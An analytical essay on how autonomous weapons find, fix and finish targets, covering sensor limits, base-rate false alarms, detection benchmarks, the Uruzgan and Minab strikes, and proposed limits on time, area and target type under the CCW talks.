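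3. Fix: imagery analysts at another site watched the same video and reported children. They could speak only to the Predator's crew, whose descriptions to the team were generally more aggressive than theirs. The crew could have passed on the report of children, but the team never learned of it.
4. Approval: the ground force had to decide whether to attack. It could have asked what the analysts had seen, or held back while the convoy was so far away.
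5. Finish: helicopter pilots fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individuals. They could have questioned the order before firing. They stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan are characteristic of women, and radioed that there might be civilian casualties.

There were 23. People took only the last of the five chances, after the first missiles had hit.

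CNA concludes that involving a human in the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome. It favours spreading human control across the whole targeting process, so that people make fewer judgements under pressure. Its evidence is the coalition's change of approach in Afghanistan from 2009. For example, planners began to consider alternatives to heavy weapons and used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. The coalition caused fewer civilian casualties over time, apparently without making its missions less effective. The strike in Uruzgan happened after these changes had begun, so they did not solve the problem completely.

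The case supports CNA's argument, since having a person at the trigger did not prevent the attack. But it is also a reason to keep a person there. The pilots stopped because they understood what the clothes meant, and a machine would act on such a detail only if its designers had prepared it to.

### When the model describes a machine

In an autonomous weapon, software handles each of the three steps. "Find" means detecting an object with a sensor, "fix" means matching it to the target profile and locating it, and "finish" means attacking it. The Harpy, which hunts radars, does all three after launch. The model describes the Harpy accurately, but the verbs cover much less than they do for a special forces unit. The unit fixes a man by working out who he is from several sources that may disagree, while the Harpy fixes a radar when a signal is close enough to one in its library.

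Steps can merge even when people are in control. The U.S. Air Force notes that when an armed, remotely piloted aircraft detects a target itself, "find" and "fix" may happen almost at once, and "target" and "engage" may not need a lengthy approval process. The steps merge further with an autonomous weapon, which people approve before launch for a kind of target and an area. None of the three verbs in "find, fix, finish" refers to this approval.

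Descriptions also tend to leave out the other steps. "Decide" comes before "find", so the short form never included it. "Exploit" makes little sense for a munition that destroys itself on impact, since it cannot search a house or question a prisoner. It also cannot capture anyone, so "finish" no longer includes the option that special forces preferred.

The later steps matter because people use them to find their mistakes. Gomez blames weak assessment for needless repeat strikes by American forces, which put crews and equipment at risk. After the Kosovo war, experts had to visit the sites to establish whether NATO aircraft had hit real Serb vehicles or decoys. An armed force that uses autonomous weapons can still send other aircraft or people to check what the weapons hit, and it must check to learn how often its target profiles are wrong. This would be harder after launching hundreds of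 weapons into territory that its troops cannot reach.

It is hard to say who first applied the phrase "find, fix, finish" to autonomous weapons. Special forces and the writers of military doctrine use it for teams of people. The Pentagon's directive and the CCW talks use other verbs for autonomous weapons, chiefly "select" and "engage". "Find, fix, finish" is therefore best read as a borrowed phrase with no official standing as a description of these weapons.

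The closest thing to an objection is about how people use the longer model. Grey Dynamics reports that some human rights organisations and legal scholars, whom it does not name, think the model's efficiency erodes due process and turns intelligence work into "automated kill chains". They are concerned about speed and about drone strikes on people whose identities analysts have inferred from data, even though humans still approve the attacks. Campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch object to letting a machine choose whom to attack, but they do not appear to have criticised the phrase "find, fix, finish".

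## Find and fix: how a weapon searches for and identifies a target

An autonomous weapon searches for objects that match its target profile within limits that people set, usually an area, a length of time and a kind of target. Before it starts, headquarters staff have usually done most of the work of choosing targets. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only some of the later steps for the foreseeable future, because a weapon can process far less information than a headquarters.

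In NATO's procedure, the last check before an attack is positive identification. The crew confirms, by eye or with electronic equipment, that the person or object in front of them is the target their commanders approved. An autonomous weapon has no crew, so the comparison with the profile has to replace that check.

### What sensors can detect

Each kind of sensor reveals some facts about an object and leaves others open.

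| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and radio signals | The type of transmitter and its direction | Who or what is near it |
| Heat | A warm engine or body, even at night | Whether the engine belongs to an army or a farmer |
| Camera images | Shape, size and markings | What a closed truck is carrying |
| Sound | The type of engine or propeller | Who is on board |

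These gaps matter less when the target is large and resembles few other things. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) surveyed existing weapons for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They found that most recognition software could identify only large, well-defined military objects. It typically recognised tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

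An empty background also helps. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a surveillance drone whose sensor found objects at sea only by distinguishing water from everything else. The sensor could not tell one floating object from another, and the approach would be useless on land.

### Stored signatures and trained networks

The older way to compare a reading with a profile dates from the 1970s. The software checks each reading against a library of signatures, which are fixed descriptions of how targets appear to a sensor, and reports whether or not it matches. The Harpy uses this method for radar signals.

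The errors this method makes are largely predictable. It misses a target if the library has no entry for it, or if the target has changed since the entry was recorded. It also flags anything else that fits an entry. A profile that amounts to "large vehicle on tracks" fits a bulldozer as well as a tank, and it misses an armoured car on wheels. Engineers can work through such cases before launch, and commanders can keep the weapon away from building sites.

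The newer method uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Engineers show it many labelled images and adjust its internal settings until its output mostly matches the labels. They don't have to specify what a tank looks like. A good network can recognise a tank from an unusual angle or half hidden by a tree, even when no stored signature would match.

A network's errors are harder to foresee, because nobody knows exactly which features it relies on. If most of the tanks in the training images stand in mud, the network may treat mud as a sign of a tank. It could then miss tanks on snow and flag tractors in wet fields. It can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow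 over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the data used to train it.

When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote, this kind of unpredictability had kept machine learning for target recognition at the research stage. Armed forces have since adopted the technology, for example in the Pentagon's Maven system.

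A network usually gives each object a score, and people set the threshold above which the system treats the object as a target. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Better training, unlike a change in threshold, can reduce both errors at once.

### The three tasks of fixing a target

To fix a target, a weapon must locate the object, track it and confirm that it is what the target profile describes.

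A system can locate something without identifying it. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention a sensor for a ground robot that located the source of gunfire with a reported accuracy of 94%. It showed soldiers the shooter's direction and distance, but not who was shooting or at whom.

Tracking means recognising that an object seen now is the same one as a moment ago. It fails if a vehicle drives behind a building and the software picks up a similar one on the other side. The weapon then follows the wrong vehicle, even if it identified the first one correctly. Fog and rain make such mix-ups more likely. Researchers have studied tracking in fog less than detection in fog, according to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026).

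Identification can fail even when the position is exactly right. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People had chosen the target, so these were not autonomous weapons. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relies on a Bloomberg investigation, explains that the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An American targeting database still listed the site as military, and the missiles appear to have hit the intended coordinates.

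The difficulty of identifying a target depends on what makes it lawful to attack. Hardly any civilians own an air-defence radar, so recognising one is nearly enough to identify a lawful target. A truck is harder because it may be a lawful target when it carries ammunition to the front but not when it carries flour to a bakery, and it looks the same on both trips. People are harder still to identify. The law of war protects a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded, but he still wears the same uniform. A civilian who joins the fighting may lose protection from attack for a time without changing clothes.

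Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, developed this point in *Targeting people* (2019). It argued that categories such as taking a direct part in hostilities are too fluid for sensors to capture, because applying them requires judging the particular situation. Detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a target, even combined with data on clothes, gestures, height and location. Shepherds, police officers and shopkeepers carry guns in many countries where wars take place.

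Better software solves only part of this problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted in 2017 that computer vision could recognise that a person was running, but not why. Software now describes scenes much better, but sometimes the footage doesn't show the reason. A man may be running to join a fight, to escape it or to catch a bus, and an overhead camera may record the same few seconds in each case. A more capable system could wait for more evidence, if it has the time and fuel. It could also treat certain gestures as a sign of surrender, as one now-retired sentry gun did with raised arms, but an unconscious soldier cannot make them.

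The difficulty is therefore much greater for people and ordinary vehicles than for radars or incoming missiles, so it is a strong argument only against profiles of people and ordinary vehicles.

### Why rare targets lead to false alarms

Even when appearance is a good guide, a weapon can make many mistakes if lawful targets are rare among the objects it examines. Suppose a weapon's search area contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its software detects 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. Most people would call this hypothetical system very good.

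It flags 9.5 of the 10 lawful targets on average. It also flags 2% of the other 990 objects, which is 19.8. Of about 29 flagged objects, only about a third are lawful targets. The general formula is:

share of flags that are lawful targets = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the proportion of all objects that are lawful targets, known as the base rate. In this example:

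(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

The result surprises people because the false-alarm rate sounds low. But it applies to 990 objects, while the detection rate applies to only 10.

The system's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. It classifies about 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 98% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that spots drones by their heat, uses two more informative measures, the share of real targets missed and the share of detections that are false. In this example, they are 5% and 68%.

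The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the place.

| Invented setting | Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Lawful targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Lawful share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, where half the ships are enemy warships | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| Busier waters with more merchant ships | 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Countryside, as in the example above | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
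| Town | 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.5% |

The same system's flags are right 98% of the time in the first setting but less than 5% of the time in the last. A test at sea is therefore a poor guide to how often the flags would be right in a town. The table also overstates how often they would be right in the town, because false alarms become more frequent against a cluttered background. If the false-alarm rate there rose from 2% to 5%, fewer than 2% of the flagged objects would be lawful targets.

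Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of flags that are lawful targets. If the software found all 10 targets in the countryside, that share would rise only from 32% to 34%. To reach 90%, the software would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 50 to about one in 940. In the town, it would need a rate of about one in 9,500.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose a different sensor, with the same error rates, examines everything the first one flags. With independent errors, about 96% of the objects that pass both checks are lawful targets. But the two sensors may well make the same errors. A tractor that resembles a rocket launcher on one camera probably resembles one on another. If the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the share of lawful targets drops to 48%.

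Commanders can also reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target by using the weapon only where there is little else to hit. Defensive systems already use information about what else is in the area. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, describes a gun that defends military bases. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones where the gun may fire.

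On land, an army might try to clear an area of civilians before it sends in the weapons. Article 36 objects that this could gradually reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone still in the area would have to show they were not a target, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. The objection has some force, since the people who stay behind in a war zone are often too old, ill or poor to leave. They count in the formula only as a small number of remaining objects, so the share of flagged objects that are lawful targets comes out high.

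The example has two limits. Some weapons make further checks after the software flags an object, so a flag does not always lead to an attack. A wrongly flagged object may also be a rock or a burnt-out tank, in which case an attack wastes a munition but harms nobody, although in a town the object is more likely to be a car with people in it.

### How well software does in tests

Few public tests use military targets. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran one for a European Defence Fund project, described in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They tested eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 frames from 80 new videos, which they had not published, so the models could not have seen them in training. Drones filmed part of the footage at a military site in France, and ground cameras filmed the rest near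 a test facility in Norway, partly in snow. The models had to find people and vehicles and draw a box around each.

Liezenga and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right only if the model's box overlaps enough with one that a person drew. A score of 27% therefore does not mean the model identified 27% of the objects.

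The best score on the drone footage was 27.1%, even with a lenient rule for overlap. That model had extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, and without it scored 17.5%. But the same training lowered its score on the footage filmed from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%.

Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect. On a stricter measure, which averages over several overlap rules, no model scored above 10% on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. Models scored above 60% only on people who took up more than about 96 by 96 pixels.

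Some of these low scores reflect errors that would not matter to a soldier. The models sometimes drew a box around a tank but left out its gun barrel. If the barrel takes up three-tenths of the correct box, the overlap is 70%, which passes the lenient rule of 50% but fails half of the stricter ones. However, even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell a tank from a van. Liezenga and colleagues had to put tanks, cars and vans in a single class, "vehicle", because the civilian footage they used for the extra training contained no tanks.

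Liezenga and colleagues conclude that software for recognising military targets still needs training on military images. The models they tested date from about 2020 to 2024, and newer or larger ones may do better.

In another test, a detector was less accurate when targets looked different from its training images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained the detector on 360 images of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On the stricter measure of average precision, it scored 86.6 out of 100 on new images of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 images of camouflaged ones.

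Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar kinds of vehicle apart, which matters if only one side in a war uses a certain tank. When Stein and colleagues added artificial images of camouflaged vehicles to the training set, the score rose to 69.9, less than half of the way back to its original level, and the score on ordinary vehicles did not fall. They used only one detector and a fairly small set of pictures from the web, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

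The two studies' scores are not comparable because one tested models that had not been trained on military data, while the other tested a detector on close-up pictures of vehicles it had been trained on. Both found that performance depends heavily on how closely the scene resembles the training images.

Bad weather has received less attention. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes detection in drone images under bad conditions as underexplored, although fog is common and lowers accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that researchers also develop and test most ground-based drone-detection software in clear air, and that two of the field's main sets of test videos contain no footage in fog or other bad weather.

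The only direct comparison between people and a fielded system comes from Maven. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system may have improved since then. The article gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, who presumably also did worse. It also doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms, so nobody can put the numbers into the base-rate formula.

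Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, gave Military Times a rough estimate that automatic targeting at the front catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. His company leaves the decision to strike to an operator.

### What public tests cannot show

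Fielded weapons could perform better than these tests suggest. Their makers can train them on military images, combine several sensors and limit them to a few kinds of target. Boulanin and Verbruggen pointed out that armed forces often classify such data, so outside researchers cannot use it or check the results. A radar-hunting weapon may be far more reliable than any of the image detectors above, because it compares signals rather than recognising vehicles in photographs.

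They could also be worse. An enemy changes its equipment and behaviour to avoid being recognised, and a fixed set of test images can't reflect those changes. Most test sets also consist mostly of pictures that contain something to find, whereas a weapon over a battlefield examines many places with nothing in them, and each could produce a false alarm. Public tests also almost never include cases that depend on conduct, such as a soldier trying to surrender.

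Reports from actual use can also mislead if they measure a different step. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, had been almost 90% effective at intercepting its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The effectiveness figure describes the finish and does not measure how often the system fixed the wrong object.

Another speaker at the same meeting explained that designers always build such a system around a model of the environment it will operate in. Outside that environment, or if the environment changes unexpectedly, the system's behaviour becomes unpredictable. A test result therefore helps predict how a fielded weapon will behave only if the tester reports the location, weather and background of the test, and commanders then use the weapon in similar conditions. Manufacturers rarely publish these details.

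### People misidentify targets too

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the right comparison is with people, who also attack the wrong targets. CNA attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces in September 2016, before Project Maven began. In the Pentagon's figures, the analysts who outperformed Maven were still wrong about one object in six.

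The base-rate formula also applies to people. A tired lookout who wrongly suspects 2% of passing cars will mostly suspect innocent drivers. People can also misjudge the base rate. The American team in Uruzgan had been warned of an attack, so it treated the first vehicles it saw as the attackers.

The most discussed recent case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed human analysts for the error. The officials said the analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

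Later reporting complicates that argument. According to The Free Press Journal, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command also seem to have expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, and that nothing reported so far shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

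Albergotti is probably right that software could have found the school if someone had set it to look. That is a reason to have machines check human target lists, but a much weaker reason to let a weapon identify targets alone, since the weapon would depend on whatever profile and data people had given it. The school was on a list of military sites, so a weapon that searched for buildings on that list would have identified it as a target.

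There is also little evidence so far that adding AI to human targeting has reduced mistakes. In an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi found no sign that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. In a companion article for the Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) also found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths rose after the military began using the software, but the software may not have caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

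A fair comparison would give people and machines the same targets, weather and time to decide, and count missed targets and false alarms separately. No public study does this for a fielded autonomous weapon. The comparison would also have to consider how errors spread. If one analyst misreads an image, a colleague may notice, but a hundred weapons with the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of object, so sending more of them does not provide an independent check.

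## Finish: how the decision to attack passes to the machine

Nobody gives an order when an autonomous weapon strikes, so the decision behind the strike came earlier. To judge such a weapon, one needs to know what the last human decision was and what the person who made it knew at the time. The last human decision is the last point at which a person settled what the weapon would attack and could have refused.

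### Three arrangements

People use the word "autonomous" for at least three arrangements, and the last human decision is different in each.

| Arrangement | Last human decision | What the person knew | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen target | To attack this object | What it looked like and where it was | How to follow and hit it |
| Area search | To launch against a class of target, in an area, for a period | That the class is lawful, and what the area probably contained | Which object to hit, where and when |
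| Group search | To launch several weapons with rules for sharing targets | The same as for an area search | Also which weapon attacks which object, and in what order |

Once a person has chosen the target, the weapon completes the attack even if it loses contact with its operator. This is terminal guidance, which the main definitions of autonomous weapons exclude. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes a test of a similar arrangement over the Utah desert in 2021. Radar on the ground detected a drone, and a person who knew this drone was the target authorised the hunt. The DroneHunter, an aircraft made by the American company Fortem Technologies, then chased the drone by itself and caught it in a net.

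The radar-hunting Harpy, for example, can search an area for two and a half hours, according to an article that Sari cites.

A munition assigned a specific target can end up searching an area for another if it is permitted to attack a substitute. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, recognises targets with a camera, and the pilot normally assigns each munition a target. Sari reports that the maker, Rafael, left users to decide whether the munition may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition.

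To illustrate a group search, Sari imagines a system like the SPICE-250 looking for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It finds several targets, ranks them and divides the attack among them. People write the ranking rules but never see the targets it finds. A commander might have spared a gun parked beside a clinic and attacked one in an open field instead, but the system will do so only if its rules cover clinics and its sensors can recognise them.

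The ICRC doubts that commanders can anticipate what complex swarms will do, because their behavior may be predictable only as probabilities. This concern is weaker for a group that follows a fixed rule, such as one weapon per target. It hardly applies if a person has given each weapon its own target, since this repeats the chosen-target arrangement for each weapon.

Lawyers disagree about whether the last human decision can meet all the law's requirements. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so that person must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it, so the machine does part of the checking after launch.

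### How knowledge of a scene ages

A person's knowledge of a scene begins to go out of date when they stop watching it. The farthest a moving object can have gone is its speed multiplied by the time since anyone last saw it. The object could be anywhere in a circle with that radius:

area = π × (speed × time)²

After half an hour, a car moving at 36 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 18 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. After ten minutes, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second can be anywhere within about 840 metres. The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay makes it four times as large.

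| Time since the last look | Person walking | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 84 m (0.02 sq km) | 600 m (1.1 sq km) |
| 10 minutes | 840 m (2.2 sq km) | 6 km (113 sq km) |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 km (20 sq km) | 18 km (1,018 sq km) |
| 2.5 hours | 12.6 km (499 sq km) | 90 km (25,447 sq km) |

These are upper limits for the speeds given. Cars mostly keep to roads, and plenty of people stay where they are.

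Civilians could have arrived from anywhere in the same circle. Suppose a commander sees no civilians near a target. Ten minutes later, anyone who was within 840 metres could have walked up to it, and any car that was within 6 kilometres could have parked beside it. To rule this out, the commander would have to know about everyone in those circles.

Losing contact with the weapon ten seconds before impact matters little if an operator has already chosen the target. A pedestrian can walk only 14 metres in that time, and the weapon is still tracking its target. But if the weapon searches an area for two and a half hours, a car near the target at the end could have been 90 kilometres away at launch.

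A person or object can become a lawful target, or stop being one, without moving. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. Sari takes another example from Britain's military manual, in which a building that houses an enemy headquarters may stop being a lawful target when the staff move out. A soldier can surrender within seconds. A warship or an air-defence radar, by contrast, usually remains military for as long as it exists.

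Armed forces already have rules for information that goes out of date. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires troops who lose sight of a person before an attack to identify that person again. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also require the attacker to keep reassessing a target even after it is on an approved list.

### Limits on time, area and target

Proposals for controlling autonomous weapons therefore rely heavily on limits that people set before launch. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS mentions limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, but doesn't specify how many minutes or square kilometres are acceptable.

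A time limit keeps the commander's knowledge from getting too old, and an area limit reduces the number of people and objects the weapon can encounter. The two limits work best together. Suppose a commander has checked that there are no civilians in the weapon's permitted area or in a strip of land around it. The area will stay clear for at least as long as it takes someone outside to cross the strip. If the strip is 840 metres wide, that is ten minutes for people on foot but only 84 seconds for cars. For cars to take half an hour, the strip would have to be 18 kilometres wide. Staff may be able to check enough land for a short mission in a small area, but they are unlikely to manage it for a long mission in a large one.

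Limits on time and area are much less effective against changes of status, since a bus carrying soldiers can drop them off a minute after launch. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier CCW drafts included this restriction, but it was gone by August 2026, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. The restriction would exclude some lawful targets, such as civilian trucks carrying ammunition, but those are the targets whose status is most likely to change during a search.

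A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage when a weapon repeats an error, though it does not make any strike more accurate. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, offers a precedent. The ICRC notes that the treaty permits munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition targets a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself.

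The main dispute is over who should set the limits. The ICRC wants states to write them into a treaty. Deveraux also stresses the decisions made before launch, but he would leave most restrictions to the planners of each mission, who would work through a checklist. He argues that planning by a trained and certified staff provides the human judgement that American policy requires, and he warns against reserving the authority to launch for unnecessarily senior officers.

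Local planners know things a treaty cannot account for, such as how busy a road is on market day. But they also want the mission to succeed, and a checklist without fixed maximums would let them extend a half-hour search to three hours. A treaty could set the maximums and let planners choose stricter limits for each mission, but states are not close to agreeing on this. In November 2026 they extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

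### What a person can do at the last moment

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the CCW talks has asked delegations whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The answer depends on what a person watching just before the strike could contribute.

A person deciding whether to attack can notice that a soldier is surrendering, that a child has walked up to the target, or that the scene no longer matches what the commander expected. They can weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, and they can call off the attack. These judgements depend on what is happening at the moment of attack, so they cannot be made in advance during the find and fix stages, although limits set beforehand can replace some of them.

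The scene is less likely to change during a short mission in a small area. This reduces the need for a last look before the attack, though the scene may still have changed.

Commanders can avoid hitting a child near the target by using the weapon only where civilians are absent, such as on some stretches of open sea. Another option Sari considers is to program the weapon to break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, although this would severely limit its military usefulness. The weapon would also need a sensor that can detect civilians, and a seeker that responds only to radar signals cannot detect them.

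**Weighing civilian harm.** Keeping the weapon away from civilians leaves less harm to weigh, but in a town somebody still has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. The ICRC notes that the advantage from destroying identical objects depends on how the wider military situation develops. A truck that matters during a battle may matter very little afterwards.

**Surrender.** Limits on where and how long a weapon operates cannot replace a person who can judge whether someone is surrendering. According to the ICRC, the law recognises no single sign of surrender, and states disagree even about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. Sensor data on a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like data on one about to raise it. Banning autonomous weapons from targeting people, as the ICRC proposes, would remove most of the problem but not all of it, because a weapon limited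 to military objects could still attack a tank whose crew is surrendering.

**Calling off the attack.** A timer can stop an attack after a set period. The ICRC would require a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself if its user cannot deactivate it in time. A 1907 treaty already required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. But a timer cannot react to news of a ceasefire, or to a report that friendly troops have entered the area. The ICRC considers advance instructions insufficient on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

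People often make poor use of the last chance to call off an attack. CNA describes a case in Afghanistan where soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In the Uruzgan strike, the helicopter pilots recognised the women's clothes only after firing. A last look therefore helps only if the person has enough time and a good enough view.

Attackers may be more careful when they are not in danger, but keeping people out of danger does not require removing them from the decision. Erich Riesen, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, told Undark that machines could be more careful than soldiers because a machine can wait, while a soldier who fears death shoots first. That may be true of a soldier on the ground, but a pilot controlling a drone from far away is also safe and can also wait.

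### What is missing after the attack

A link also carries information back to the operator. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons with little or no link may leave no video or operator's log. Without these records, it is hard to learn from an attack, check whether it was lawful or establish who was responsible, and violations are easier to deny. A drone that returns can bring back a recording, but a munition will probably destroy its own when it explodes.

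How much of the record is missing depends on the arrangement. If an operator chose the target, the force may have a record that runs until contact ended and includes the object selected. After an area search without a link, the force has only its launch orders and the weapon's settings, which show what the weapon could have attacked but not what it did. After a group search, the force may not know which weapon hit which object, or whether two hit the same one.

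Much of CNA's account of Uruzgan concerns what people saw on video and told each other. If a weapon out of contact made the same mistake, investigators could still examine the wreckage and interview witnesses, but they might never learn which sensor reading triggered the attack.

The force also receives no assessment of the damage unless it sends someone or something to look. Suppose it launches 100 weapons and each makes one strike. Observers can check only 40 of the strikes, and they find that two hit the wrong object. The error rate in the checked strikes is 5%, but the other 60 may have been in worse weather or among more civilians. The force knows for certain only that between 2 and 62 of the 100 strikes hit the wrong object.

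Deveraux quotes American policy, which requires these systems to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". He also recommends standard procedures for investigating unintended attacks and suggests a database of mishaps like the Pentagon's for aviation safety. These proposals are sensible, but the database would omit most errors that nobody observed, whereas air accident investigators can often consult a flight recorder.

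Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that negotiators had deleted from the CCW draft a requirement that a weapon's effects be "traceable and explainable". By August the draft again required both, and the ICRC urged states to keep them.

### How far jamming and speed justify it

The military case for removing the person rests mainly on jamming and speed, since a weapon that needs a person's approval is useless if the approval cannot arrive in time. According to Small Wars Journal, drones that operate without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine, and in a reported test there in 2024, drones also selected the people they attacked. Jamming and speed are real problems, but they do not justify all three arrangements equally.

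Jamming supports the case for autonomy most strongly when a person has already examined the target and decided to attack it, because the weapon only has to finish the approach. Without terminal guidance, it might miss and hit something else, so this autonomy may even protect bystanders. The case is weaker if contact ends long before impact, or if the weapon loses sight of its target and has to find it again.

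During an area search, jamming can prevent anyone from approving the strike, but it is not evidence that the object is a lawful target. Armed forces could require a weapon that loses contact to hold its fire, return or destroy itself, so choosing one that attacks without a link is also a human decision. The ICRC argues that the law may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene.

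The argument from jamming is therefore fairly good for hunting air-defence radars, which endanger any crew sent to find them and resemble few civilian objects, but poor for hunting trucks near a town. Speed is a strong reason to let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles, but a much weaker one for a search that lasts hours. Small Wars Journal calls for clearer Pentagon guidance on when commanders may take people out of the loop, especially where the enemy is jamming signals. The guidance would be more useful if it treated these cases separately.

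For a group search, the better argument for removing human approval is the number of targets. One operator who spends 20 seconds on each of 100 vehicles needs more than 33 minutes, by which time the first vehicle could have driven 20 kilometres, so human approval can go out of date too. But ten operators could approve the same targets in a little over three minutes, or each weapon could attack as soon as an operator approved its target. The obstacle is then a shortage of staff and communication links, which an armed force can partly fix by spending more. Jamming may even be a reason to avoid group searches, because weapons that divide targets among themselves usually have to communicate, and if the enemy breaks those links, several may attack the same object.

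## Air: from radar-hunting missiles to drones in Ukraine

The Israeli Harpy, which finds, fixes and finishes enemy radars by itself, is the clearest example of an area search in the air. The last human decision is to launch it. Saxon (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that this is a decision to send the missile rather than a judgement about a target.

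The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given accounts of the weapon that are hard to reconcile. It wrote in promotional material that the Harpy "operates autonomously, detecting, engaging and destroying emitting enemy radar". But in June 2015 its communications office told Saxon by email that there is "always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes". The office added that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems.

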